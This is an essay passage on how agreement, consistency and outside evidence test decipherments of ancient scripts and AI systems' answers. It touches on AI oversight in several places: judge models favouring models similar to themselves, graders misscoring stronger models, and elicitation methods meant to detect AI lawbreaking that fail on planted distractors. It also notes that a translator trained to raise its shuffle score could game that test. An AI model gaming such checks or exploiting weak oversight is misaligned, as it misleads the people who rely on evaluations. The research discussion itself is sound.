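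Wilson admitted that the translators agreed on names partly because they had adopted sign values from Rawlinson and Hincks. Grote and the Dean declined to judge how anyone had worked out the sounds of the signs, and left readers to decide what the agreement proved. Wilkinson thought the translations were too similar for the method to be arbitrary. He also pointed out that the scribes wrote numbers with numerals, so agreement about numbers didn't test whether the translators had the sounds right.

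Even with a definite but wrong key, the four would have spelled the 39 countries in much the same way if they had all used it. The names therefore show only that different people could apply the rules and get the same result. That was worth showing because sceptics had said the rules were too loose. The agreement about meaning is stronger evidence. A wrong key would have turned most of the inscription into strings of sounds that were not words, and four people inventing a story from them would be unlikely to come up with the same campaigns, hunts and temple repairs. A fifth inscription with its signs scrambled would have shown how much agreement the shared method could produce by itself.

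Scholars have since found some of the errors that the translators shared. Rawlinson and Talbot both ended the name of the king's father in a form of *ili*, and both put the god Nabu in the name of the king's grandfather. Historians now call these men Ashur-resh-ishi and Mutakkil-Nusku. Neither translator could have seen the other's packet, so the shared errors probably came from something both had learned or assumed beforehand. Disagreement gave a better warning of error, because when the four translators called one god Vul, Yem, Iv and Ao, at least three of them had to be wrong. All four were, since the god is Adad in Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*, a modern online edition. Even so, the three who translated the opening lines connected him with tempests, thunder or floods, which fits Adad, a storm god.

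The test did not convince everyone. The French Assyriologist Joachim Menant wrote in 1886 that it had obliged doubters to accept the principles of the decipherment, but *On Assyriology*, published in 1878, replies to an attack by the Semitic scholar Paul de Lagarde.

### Ugaritic in 1930

The decipherers of Ugaritic were also only partly independent, but they made different mistakes, which helped them correct each other. Excavators at Ras Shamra, on the Syrian coast, found the first tablets in May 1929. Charles Virolleaud, who was responsible for publishing them, released drawings before he could read them. He suggested that the script was an alphabet, because it had so few signs, and that the language was probably Semitic, because most words had three or four signs. A sign that stood before what looked like a name at the start of a letter probably meant "to", which would make it *l* if the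 language was Semitic.

Hans Bauer, a professor at Halle who had broken codes for Germany in the First World War, started from these drawings and suggestions. He gave sounds to 20 signs within five days, according to COJS's *Ugaritic Alphabet Tablet, 14th-13th century BCE*. Richardson (1976), in *Tri-literal verbs with a weak final radical y in Ugaritic*, traces his errors to a guess that a certain word was *mlk*, "king", from which he took his values for *m* and *k*. Bauer missed evidence against these values in the texts. With them, the plural of "king" never appeared, and *m*, which he took to be the common word for "from", stood alone as a word in only one tablet.

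Édouard Dhorme, in Jerusalem, published his own decipherment in August 1930 and corrected Bauer's mistakes in September. By December Bauer had revised his key. Richardson calls Dhorme's work independent, but Dhorme had read a newspaper article by Bauer, had seen the tablets in Paris and was probably in regular contact with Virolleaud. Their final agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent solvers would be. The corrections are more useful, because anyone could check the reasons for them in the texts. Only Bauer used his wrong values for *m* and *k*, so comparing the solutions could reveal them, whereas the comparison in 1857 could not reveal a wrong value that all the translators used.

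Two other facts support the Ugaritic key without relying on agreement. Workers in Paris finished cleaning a second batch of tablets on 20 September 1930, and within four days Virolleaud found that the key he had worked out from the first batch also fitted the second. The decipherers also did not read every text as Semitic. *Etruscan Affinities in a Ras Shamra Tablet* notes that Dhorme left out one fairly long tablet because it was in an unknown language. Some of the tablets turned out to be in Hurrian, which is not related to Ugaritic.

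### How many judges is ten judges?

A simple formula estimates how much agreement is worth when judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that *n* judges each estimate a number, that their errors have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. If someone averages the estimates, the variance of the error in the average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For *m* independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges who would be equally accurate:

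m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judges with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6 provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent judges, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6) ≈ 1.6. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

| Correlation r | 4 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 | none |
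| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula holds if all the judges are equally accurate, the errors of every pair are equally correlated, and the errors average out to zero. If every judge overestimates by ten, the average will be ten too high however many judges there are. The formula is also meant for averages of numbers, while most questions about a decipherment, such as whether a sign stands for *m*, have an answer that is either right or wrong.

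For yes-or-no questions, the reliability of a unanimous verdict depends on how the correlation between judges arises, as well as on *r*. Suppose ten judges are each right 80 percent of the time, with r = 0.6. If the correlation arises because all ten repeat the same source 60 percent of the time and judge separately otherwise, they would be unanimously right on about 52 percent of questions and unanimously wrong on 12 percent. A unanimous verdict would then be correct 81 percent of the time, hardly better than one judge's verdict. If the correlation arises because some questions are harder for everyone, the figure is 91 percent under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial). Ten equally accurate but independent judges would all be wrong on about one question in ten million.

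### The same wrong answers

AI models often make the same mistakes. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were systematically correlated. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) designed a measure of similarity that adjusts for how often two accurate models would agree just by being right. It also uses the probability each model gives to each answer. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

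In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42 percent for 349 models and 12,032 exam questions from one public leaderboard, compared with 13 percent if models picked wrong answers at random. For 71 models and 14,042 questions from another leaderboard, it was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent at random. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 percent of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

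Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. But accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The best models from several companies may therefore be less independent than they appear.

Some of this agreement may come from the exams rather than from similarity between models. Exam writers choose tempting wrong answers, so two people who both got a question wrong would also pick the same wrong answer more often than chance. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both find the right one will count as having made the same mistake. Accurate models would do this most often, which could explain some of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

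The 60 percent figure is a rate of agreement, so it should not go into the formula as r = 0.6. Another experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to what the formula requires. Twenty models rated how well the résumé suited the job description in 1,800 pairs, and the researchers rated 450 pairs by hand. They treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, which would make ten such models worth about 1.5 independent ones. This probably overstates the problem, because a mistake in a human rating shows up as an error in every model.

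Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade the others' answers. Each judge scored weaker models too high because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It scored stronger models too low because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were incorrect. The second problem matters most when the system being tested is more capable than its judges.

Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right on 99.6 percent of questions.

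At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. This doesn't show that the models collectively knew nearly all the answers, because if 15 people guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time. Without an answer key, no one could have identified the best model and followed it.

### When a second model disagrees

If two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, however similar the models are. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether disagreement could reveal errors when nobody has the correct answers. One model answered a question, and a second model read the answer. The researchers then calculated how improbable the second model found each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). If it gives the *T* tokens of an answer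 probabilities p₁ to p_T, its surprise is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

A high value suggests an error. The usual alternative, measuring how uncertain the first model is about its own answer, doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong.

Gorbett and Jana paired wrong answers with right ones and scored each method by how often it gave the wrong answer the higher warning. Guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average across 15 pairs of models, and the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. On school maths problems, the scores were 0.62 and 0.58.

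On MMLU, using a second model from a different family helped more than using a stronger one. The warnings were no better when the second model was much more accurate than the first, and the highest scores came from pairs of models that were about the same size but from different developers. In the clearest case, Qwen read OLMo's answers and the score rose from 0.50 to 0.90. Although the two models were similar in size, Qwen was still the stronger one, answering 72 percent of the questions correctly compared with OLMo's 56 percent. The test also covered only 15 pairs, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from greater accuracy.

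On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, a stronger second model did help. Pairs with a large gap in accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small gap. A model needs the relevant facts to detect a false answer, and two models of similar ability may lack the same ones. When Qwen checked answers from Mistral, which is about as accurate on this task, the score was 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. On the maths problems, Gorbett and Jana found no clear relationship between the score and the gap in accuracy.

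Asking the second model to answer the question too, then comparing the answers, took more computing but worked much better on the maths problems, with a score of 0.90. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In every pair, the checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked. The study therefore doesn't show whether weaker models can catch a stronger one's errors, which is the case that matters when an AI system knows more than anyone available to check it.

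### What would make AI agreement informative

Agreement on a detail is more convincing than agreement on a choice between a few options. If two solvers both get a question with four options wrong, they will pick the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. If they both give the same unusual spelling of a lost king's name, chance is an unlikely explanation. Either they are right or something they share led them both to that spelling.

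AI systems will often have learned from the same published literature. Scholars have suggested for decades that the fish sign in the Indus script stands for *mīn*, which means "fish" in Tamil and sounds like a word for "star". If two AI systems give that reading, they may only be repeating those scholars. Agreement on the value of a sign for which nobody has ever proposed a reading would be harder to attribute to a shared source.

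The two systems could each work from a different half of the inscriptions, without access to the internet or each other's results, and seal their keys before anyone compared them. If the keys assigned the same values to most of the common signs, the method would at least have passed a test that Raghavendra's Sanskrit keys for an invented corpus failed. The systems should also use different methods. If both match pictures to Tamil words, they can agree because the pictures suggest the same words, whether or not the inscriptions are in Tamil.

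Agreement between models would also be stronger evidence if they had different training data, but outsiders rarely know what data a company has used, and two companies may have used many of the same web pages. Models trained to match majority answers would agree even more often, whether or not the majority was right. Researchers can estimate how often models make the same mistake by testing them on similar questions with known answers. That estimate may be too low for harder questions, on which the models could share errors that nobody has noticed.

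An easier check is to ask the systems the same question without the evidence. Suppose two systems analyse data from different groups of patients and both attribute a drug's failure to the same gene. If they also name that gene without seeing any patient data, their agreement is weak evidence about the patients. If they name different genes without the data but agree on a third once they see it, their agreement probably came from the data. They could still both be wrong if the two datasets share a flaw, such as coming from hospitals that gave the drug only to their sickest patients.

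## What does consistency across many texts show?

A critic can test a single solver's key by checking whether it works the same way in every text. If a decipherer reads a sign as *ma* in one inscription and *ti* in the next, whenever that is convenient, the key can produce almost any sentence. Scholars therefore expect a sign to keep its value wherever it occurs. Before reading texts that need a second value, the decipherer should give a rule for when it applies. Scholars also look for grammatical patterns in the readings that nobody built into the key.

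### A turkey, a dog and the number eleven

In 1952 the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov argued that Maya scribes wrote in syllables. His evidence was that signs kept the same sound values in different words. He started with two signs that Diego de Landa, a sixteenth-century Spanish bishop, had recorded as *ku* and *l*. In a Maya book now in Dresden, Landa's *ku* and an unknown sign accompany a picture of a turkey. The Yucatec Maya word for turkey is *kutz*, so Knorozov read the unknown sign as *tzu*, with a silent final vowel. The same sign begins the word beside a picture of a dog, and Landa's *l* ends it. If *l* is really *lu*, the word is *tzu-lu*, and *tzul* is an old word for dog. The book also has a damaged sign followed by *lu* and *ku* where the number eleven, *buluk*, ought to appear.

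Knorozov chose the value *tzu* to fit the word for turkey, so that word can't be used to test the value. When he came to the word for dog, he had only a silent vowel left to choose.

He also proposed that a silent vowel repeats the vowel before it, as in *ku-tzu*. Many words break this rule. In 1998 Stephen Houston, David Stuart and John Robertson argued that scribes broke it to show that the main vowel was long or otherwise complex, as in *ba-ki* for *baak*, "bone". Specialists still dispute the details, but related languages preserve evidence of which words had such vowels, so linguists can test the 1998 proposal against them.

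Maya scribes also liked to vary their spelling, which gave decipherers a stricter test. The name of Pakal, a seventh-century king of Palenque, means "shield", and scribes wrote it sometimes as a picture of a shield and sometimes as *pa-ka-la*. They had more than ten signs for *u*, "his" or "her", and wrote the same phrase sometimes with one and sometimes with another. When two signs replace each other like this, they may have the same sound. If they do, the sound of the better-known sign should also work in other words where only the rarer one occurs. A decipherer cannot control which signs scribes exchanged more than 1,000 years ago, so a wrong sound should soon produce nonsense.

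One replacement is not enough to show that two written forms sound the same, because scribes could also exchange words with similar meanings. One text may record that a king died, and another that he "entered the road". A decipherer who took those for two spellings of one word would get the sounds wrong.

### Totals for men and women

Linear B shows how applying a key to a script can reveal grammar. Alice Kober had found that the word for "total" has one form in lists of men and another in lists of women. With Michael Ventris's sound values, these forms read *to-so* and *to-sa*. The Greek for "so many" is *tosoi* for men and *tosai* for women, and scribes regularly left off an *i* in that position.

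Part of this match was guaranteed, because Kober's work had already led Ventris to give the two final signs the same consonant. But their vowels came largely from other evidence, so the men's form could have ended in *a*.

The missing *i* would be suspicious if Ventris had dropped it only where it was inconvenient. But a rule that applies to every word can fail on words the decipherer has not yet looked at.

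Gerard Cheshire's reading of the Voynich manuscript lacked that restriction. In 2019 Cheshire, then at the University of Bristol, announced that the manuscript's language was "proto-Romance", an unrecorded relative of languages such as Spanish and Italian. He gave the signs fixed letters but interpreted the resulting words much more freely. Lisa Fagin Davis, a specialist in medieval manuscripts, objected that he guessed a word's meaning, often from a nearby picture, and then searched dictionaries of various Romance languages until he found something suitable. The university withdrew its announcement after specialists complained.

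A longer text does less to test such a reading, because every extra word brings another choice of dictionary.

### The same mistake everywhere

A wrong key can be perfectly consistent, as when someone reads every Latin letter with a Cherokee sound.

Ventris's grid shows how many wrong readings can be consistent across texts. The grid alone did not determine which sounds belonged to its rows and columns. With 12 consonants and five vowels, there are 12! × 5!, or about 57 billion, ways to assign them. All of them fit the alternating endings equally well, because renaming a whole row or column leaves every pattern intact. Ventris needed place names, and then Greek, to choose between them.

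Consistency is therefore useful evidence only if a wrong key could have produced inconsistent readings. A program that looks up each sign in a list will always give it the same value. The Sanskrit keys that Raghavendra fitted to invented texts each followed their own rules, yet they disagreed with one another about most of the signs. Grammar is a better test, unless the decipherer has also reconstructed the language, as happened in the Isthmian dispute.

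### Shuffling a whale's conversation

Translators of animal calls have the same problem in an extreme form. If an AI system turned sperm whale clicks into fluent English, nobody could compare the result with a correct translation. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test that uses only the English output.

First, someone divides a recorded exchange into turns by which animal is calling, and the system translates each turn separately. A language model then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns shuffled, and picks the version that reads more naturally. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the original order, so guessing would score 0.5. Paradise and colleagues sampled ten of the 719 ways to shuffle six turns. They ran each comparison twice, once with each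 version first, because some models tend to pick whichever version comes first.

The test depends on the system translating each turn separately. If it saw the whole conversation, it could invent a coherent story about diving and feeding. If it invents each turn without seeing the others, it has no way to make a reply fit the question before it.

No whale translations are available to try the test on, so the researchers used human languages. They had 15 OpenAI models translate the first six paragraphs of 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little text online. GPT-5 judged the order of the paragraphs, and on articles originally in English it picked the right order 96 percent of the time. GPT-4 separately scored each translation against the English version of the article. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten languages that GPT-5 had invented to be unlike human ones.

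| Correlation between the shuffle score and the comparison with English | Wikipedia languages | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged for each translating model | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Averaged for each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For individual Wikipedia translations the correlation was only 0.54, partly because English Wikipedia articles are often not direct translations. The averages may also make the test look better than it is, because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and almost any sensible measure would rank the newer ones higher. The models also received a description of each invented language before translating it. The experiments show that the score can separate good translators from poor ones, but they did not include a translator with a systematically wrong key.

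### What the whale theory assumes

Paradise and colleagues also prove a result about choosing a translator by its score. Suppose there are F possible translators and m independent recordings, and a researcher picks the translator with the lowest error on those recordings. With probability 1 − δ, its expected error on new recordings will exceed that of the best available translator by at most

√(2 ln(F/δ) / m)

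With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible translators and 100,000 recordings, the gap is at most about 0.12 with 99 percent probability. The proof assumes that the researcher can search every translator, which is not feasible in practice. More importantly, "error" here can mean failure on the shuffle test. In that case, the result guarantees a translator with nearly the best available shuffle score, but it doesn't establish that a good score means a correct translation.

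*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) uses Welsh sentences about which animals eat which to illustrate how comparing sentences can suggest what words mean. Suppose a reader knows no Welsh but knows that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring and sharks eat sharks. The sentence *bwytaodd siarc siarc* names one animal twice, so *siarc* is probably "shark". *Eog* appears with *siarc* in another sentence, so it is probably "salmon", which leaves *bennog* as "herring".

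In their mathematical version, the translator's error is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of things that English can name, r is the number that the other language can name, d is the average number of facts about each thing, α measures how far the two languages agree about those facts, and m is the number of sentences. The second term shrinks towards zero as m grows, but the first doesn't. If whales said exactly the same things about two kinds of squid, no number of recordings would reveal which word meant which. A richer language, with a larger d, leaves fewer such ambiguities.

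This theory assumes that the correct translator is among the candidates, and that a language model can measure how plausible a translated whale conversation is. The second assumption is hard to check for an animal that navigates by sonar.

The shuffle test would also miss some errors. Paradise and colleagues point out that if each turn began with a number, a translator that got only the numbers right could score perfectly, though a reader would notice this at once. A translator that recognised greetings and farewells but invented everything between them might also score above 0.5, and a reader would find that harder to notice. A translator that always rendered "mother" as "father" would score above 0.5 too, since the conversation would still make more sense in order. The test can also fail a correct translator if cows only ever call "I'm here. Where are you?", because the order of the calls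 then makes no difference.

Training a translator to raise its shuffle score would weaken the test further, because it could produce wrong translations whose order happens to sound right. Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University call instead for controlled experiments that measure how the animals respond, according to Ynetnews' *Talking to animals as people fantasize*. Paradise and colleagues hope to avoid playing sounds to animals, because it can disturb them, sometimes with lasting effects.

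### Three forecasts that cannot all be right

Inconsistency is often more informative than consistency. Suppose an AI system makes three forecasts about a new drug:

- It has a 60 percent chance of passing its trial.
- If it passes, regulators have a 90 percent chance of approving it.
- It has a 30 percent chance of both passing and winning approval.

Any two of these could be true together, but all three can't. The first two imply that the chance of passing and winning approval is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent.

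A gambler could exploit the mistake if the system accepted bets at these odds. For $0.30, he buys a bet that pays $1 if the drug passes its trial and wins approval. He also sells the system a bet that pays $1 if the drug wins approval, for $0.90, and agrees to refund the $0.90 if the drug fails its trial. Finally, he sells it a bet that pays $0.90 if the drug passes, for $0.54.

| Outcome | Bet on both | Bet on approval | Bet on passing | Gambler's total |
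|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails trial | −$0.30 | $0 | +$0.54 | +$0.24 |
| Passes, approval | +$0.70 | −$0.10 | −$0.36 | +$0.24 |
| Passes, no approval | −$0.30 | +$0.90 | −$0.36 | +$0.24 |

The gambler makes $0.24 whatever happens, so he doesn't need to know anything about the drug. But he can't tell from his profit which forecast is wrong. Lowering the first to 33 percent, lowering the second to 50 percent or raising the third to 54 percent would each remove the contradiction. All three could also be wrong, and a system that gave 60, 50 and 30 percent would pass the check even if the drug had no chance.

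### Checking answers that nobody can score

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this reasoning to AI systems whose individual answers people could not score. Their clearest case was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing about the game, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. In 0.09 percent of 200,000 positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Even a beginner can see that at least one evaluation in each of those cases was badly wrong. A deliberate search for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

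The language models of the time did much worse. GPT-4's forecasts seriously violated Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A, in 59 percent of tests. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Fluri and colleagues also told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious contradictions between its answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent of tests, but those between its answers to two wordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

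A more consistent forecaster is often a more accurate one. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by the profit a gambler could make from it, and compared this with accuracy once the outcomes were known. For the rule in the drug example, the correlation between consistency and accuracy across forecasters was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. The correlations were weaker for other rules. On the second set, forecasters whose answers to opposite questions were more consistent were, if anything, less accurate. The paper tested only a few models, and a better model will tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

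But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, only that kind reliably became rarer, and accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster can pass several consistency checks by answering 50 percent to every question, because opposite events then add up to 100 percent and two wordings of a question always get the same answer. The rule in the drug example would expose this forecaster, because half of 50 percent is 25 percent, not 50. A model can also appear consistent by rarely answering. In *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had 6.6 times less contradiction than another model but hardly ever committed to an answer.

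*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of repairing contradictions in GPT-5.1's forecasts. It measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations where one event implies another |
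|---|---|---|
| Move forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Train a model on the forecasts and the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −82.5% |

The first two methods removed every measured violation, yet one made the forecasts slightly better and the other made them worse. The most accurate method left some contradictions. When it had no access to the reasoning behind the forecasts, its improvement in accuracy shrank to 2.7 percent. This suggests much of the benefit came from weighing the evidence for conflicting forecasts, which arithmetic alone cannot do.

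Current models contradict themselves less. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven of them short records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. Each model estimated the chance of an event directly, then estimated the chance of each possible cause and the chance of the event given that cause. Potash asked every question in a separate session, so the model could not adjust one answer to match another. Combining the answers about causes should give the direct estimate. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the combined and direct estimates differed by an average of less than two percentage points.

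Because Potash had written the problems, he knew the correct probabilities. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). When the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct estimate was usually the worse one, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the combined estimate was worse on average. Nobody could have known which estimate to distrust in each model without the correct probabilities. Even where GPT-6.1 Sol's two estimates nearly matched, its direct estimate was off by the equivalent of about six percentage points for a probability near 50 percent.

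### Looking for what a model believes

Some researchers have tried to use consistency to find true answers as well as to detect false ones. A language model may give an answer that conflicts with information it has learned, for example by repeating a popular misconception. Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), looked for that information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations for each copy into a probability. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the two probabilities, training minimises

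(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from answering 50 percent to everything. The training uses no correct answers. The researchers expected that truth would satisfy these conditions and that few other features of a model would.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the consistency conditions perfectly. One such property is having more than ten words. If p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 for long questions, and the reverse for short ones, both parts of the formula are zero for every question, even though the probe has measured only length. As with the rows of Ventris's grid, the consistency conditions don't determine which labelling is correct.

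The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether training finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Several methods, including contrast-consistent search, often learned to detect which word was there, and did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive. When the prompt instead mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, the methods learned Alice's opinion.

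A newer method, internal coherence maximisation, adds a stronger condition. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) start with a few randomly labelled claims and add or revise labels one at a time. They prefer sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and subtract points for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a sum as correct. Without that penalty, the search can give every claim the same label, which makes each label easy to predict. The researchers then train the model on the labels it produced.

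On a test of common misconceptions, this training reached 90.9 percent accuracy, compared with 92.0 percent for training on the correct answers. On school maths, the figures were 77.0 and 78.1 percent. In another task, the model had to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. People's labels were perfectly consistent but only 60 percent accurate, while the method reached about 80 percent.

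So coherence can recover a great deal, but only from what the model already represents. Wen and colleagues showed this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem pointed to that rule. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that such methods succeed when the model's initial expectations already closely approximate how the data arise. If everything the model has read about a question is mistaken, the most coherent answer may repeat the mistake.

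Finding out what a model believes may also be easier than these methods suggest. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many of its answers and decisions, then tests how well a single probability stated by the model can replace that inferred belief. For the best models, the stated probability keeps more than 90 percent of the inferred belief's predictive power. But predicting what a model will do doesn't show that its belief is true, because a model can act consistently on a false one.

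*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods, including a less computationally demanding relative of internal coherence maximisation, in cases where something other than truth was easy to detect. When a maths prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, nearly every method sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic.

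Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the correct labels. Someone using such a method to detect AI lawbreaking that people would miss would have no labels, so the method could fail without warning. Canavan and colleagues recommend first testing methods on questions with known answers and a planted distraction, such as the character's opinion, to see whether the method finds the answer or the distraction.

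## What can be checked outside the text, or by a machine?

A physical object can sometimes show whether a claim matches the world, which consistency among texts, or among a model's answers, cannot do. If a decipherer reads the writing on a pot as the name of a drink, a chemist who knows nothing about the script can find out what the pot held.

### A labelled pot from Río Azul

At Río Azul, in northeastern Guatemala, archaeologists opened a Maya tomb of about AD 460 to 480. One pot had painted glyphs, and a liquid had left marks inside it. David Stuart read some of the glyphs as *ka-ka-wa*, which spells *kakaw*, or cacao, with a silent final vowel of the kind Yuri Knorozov had proposed.

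Chemists then tested residues from several of the tomb's vessels for theobromine and caffeine, both of which cacao contains. They used high-pressure liquid chromatography, in which a pump forces a dissolved sample through a tube packed with fine particles. Each compound takes a different time to come out, so the chemists could compare those times with the times for pure samples. *Cacao Residues in Ancient Maya Vessels from Rio Azul, Guatemala* (Hall, Tarka and colleagues, 1990) reports definite signs of cacao in four vessels, including the labelled one. Stuart was one of the paper's five authors, and two of the others worked for the chocolate company Hershey.

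The test was not blind, because the researchers already knew Stuart's reading when they decided what to look for. But their expectation of cacao could not affect whether the pot contained theobromine, and the chemical analysis did not use Stuart's sign values.

The match is weaker evidence if Maya pots often held cacao whatever was painted on them. At Colha, in Belize, 3 of 14 spouted vessels, a type archaeologists had long called chocolate pots, contained theobromine and caffeine, according to Science News' *The Original Cocoa Treat*. At that rate, a wrong reading would have matched about one time in five, so the match could multiply the odds that Stuart's reading is right by at most 4.7. The rate in the Río Azul tomb was probably higher, since three other vessels there also held cacao. If half the pots in such a tomb held cacao, the match could at most double the odds. Much of the case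 for the reading therefore still rests on the spelling, whose signs have the same sounds in other words.

A rarer substance makes a better test. *Metabolomics-based analysis of miniature flask contents identifies tobacco mixture use* recounts that researchers found nicotine in a miniature Maya vessel. Specialists read the text on it as "the home of his tobacco", and several Maya groups still use the text's word for tobacco, *may*. Few pots can have held tobacco, so a wrong reading would have been unlikely to match the contents by chance.

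Outside evidence also needs experts to interpret it, and they disagree. Some American plants other than cacao, such as yaupon holly, also contain caffeine and theobromine, so Ford, Williams and de Vries (2022), in *New light on the use of Theobroma cacao by Late Classic Maya*, accept a residue as cacao only if it also contains a significant amount of theophylline.

### Sums on Linear A tablets

Scholars can use arithmetic to establish the meaning of a word in an undeciphered script. They can read the numerals in Linear A, and many of its tablets are accounts. On one tablet from Hagia Triada, in southern Crete, seven entries have the numbers 12, 12, 6, 24, 5, 3 and 4. A two-sign word appears below them with their sum, 66. The same word introduces sums on other tablets, so it must mean "total" or something close to it.

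If the number after the word could have been anything from 1 to 100, it would match the sum of the entries by chance on one tablet in 100, and on two tablets in a row one time in 10,000. The match is slightly off on another tablet from the same site, where the entries add up to 131 but the scribe wrote 130½. Such a small error is hard to explain unless the scribe was adding up the entries.

With sound values borrowed from Linear B, the word is *ku-ro*. Those values could all be wrong and the word would still mean "total", because that meaning comes from the sums. The sums are therefore little evidence of which language the Minoans spoke. Cyrus Gordon, who thought it was Semitic, connected *ku-ro* with the Semitic *kull*, "all", but supporters of other languages have proposed their own matches. The sums can rule out a decipherment that reads *ku-ro* as a god or a kind of wine, but they can't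 test the readings of most other words. Many scholars take a similar word, *ki-ro*, to mean "owed", but no sum confirms this meaning in the same way.

### Factors that anyone can multiply

Some AI answers can be checked as simply as the Minoan sums, and far more completely. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the two factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) number, on 3 September 2026. A security company published the number as part of a series challenging codebreakers. The factors of the 896-bit RSA-896 followed 16 days later.

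Peter Hall asked in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (*Scientific American*, 2026) whether Lu had really used only "good old pencil and paper". He had used an AI coding agent. But multiplying the factors together confirms that they are correct, even if everything the solver says about finding them is false. A second quick computation confirms that neither factor can be split further.

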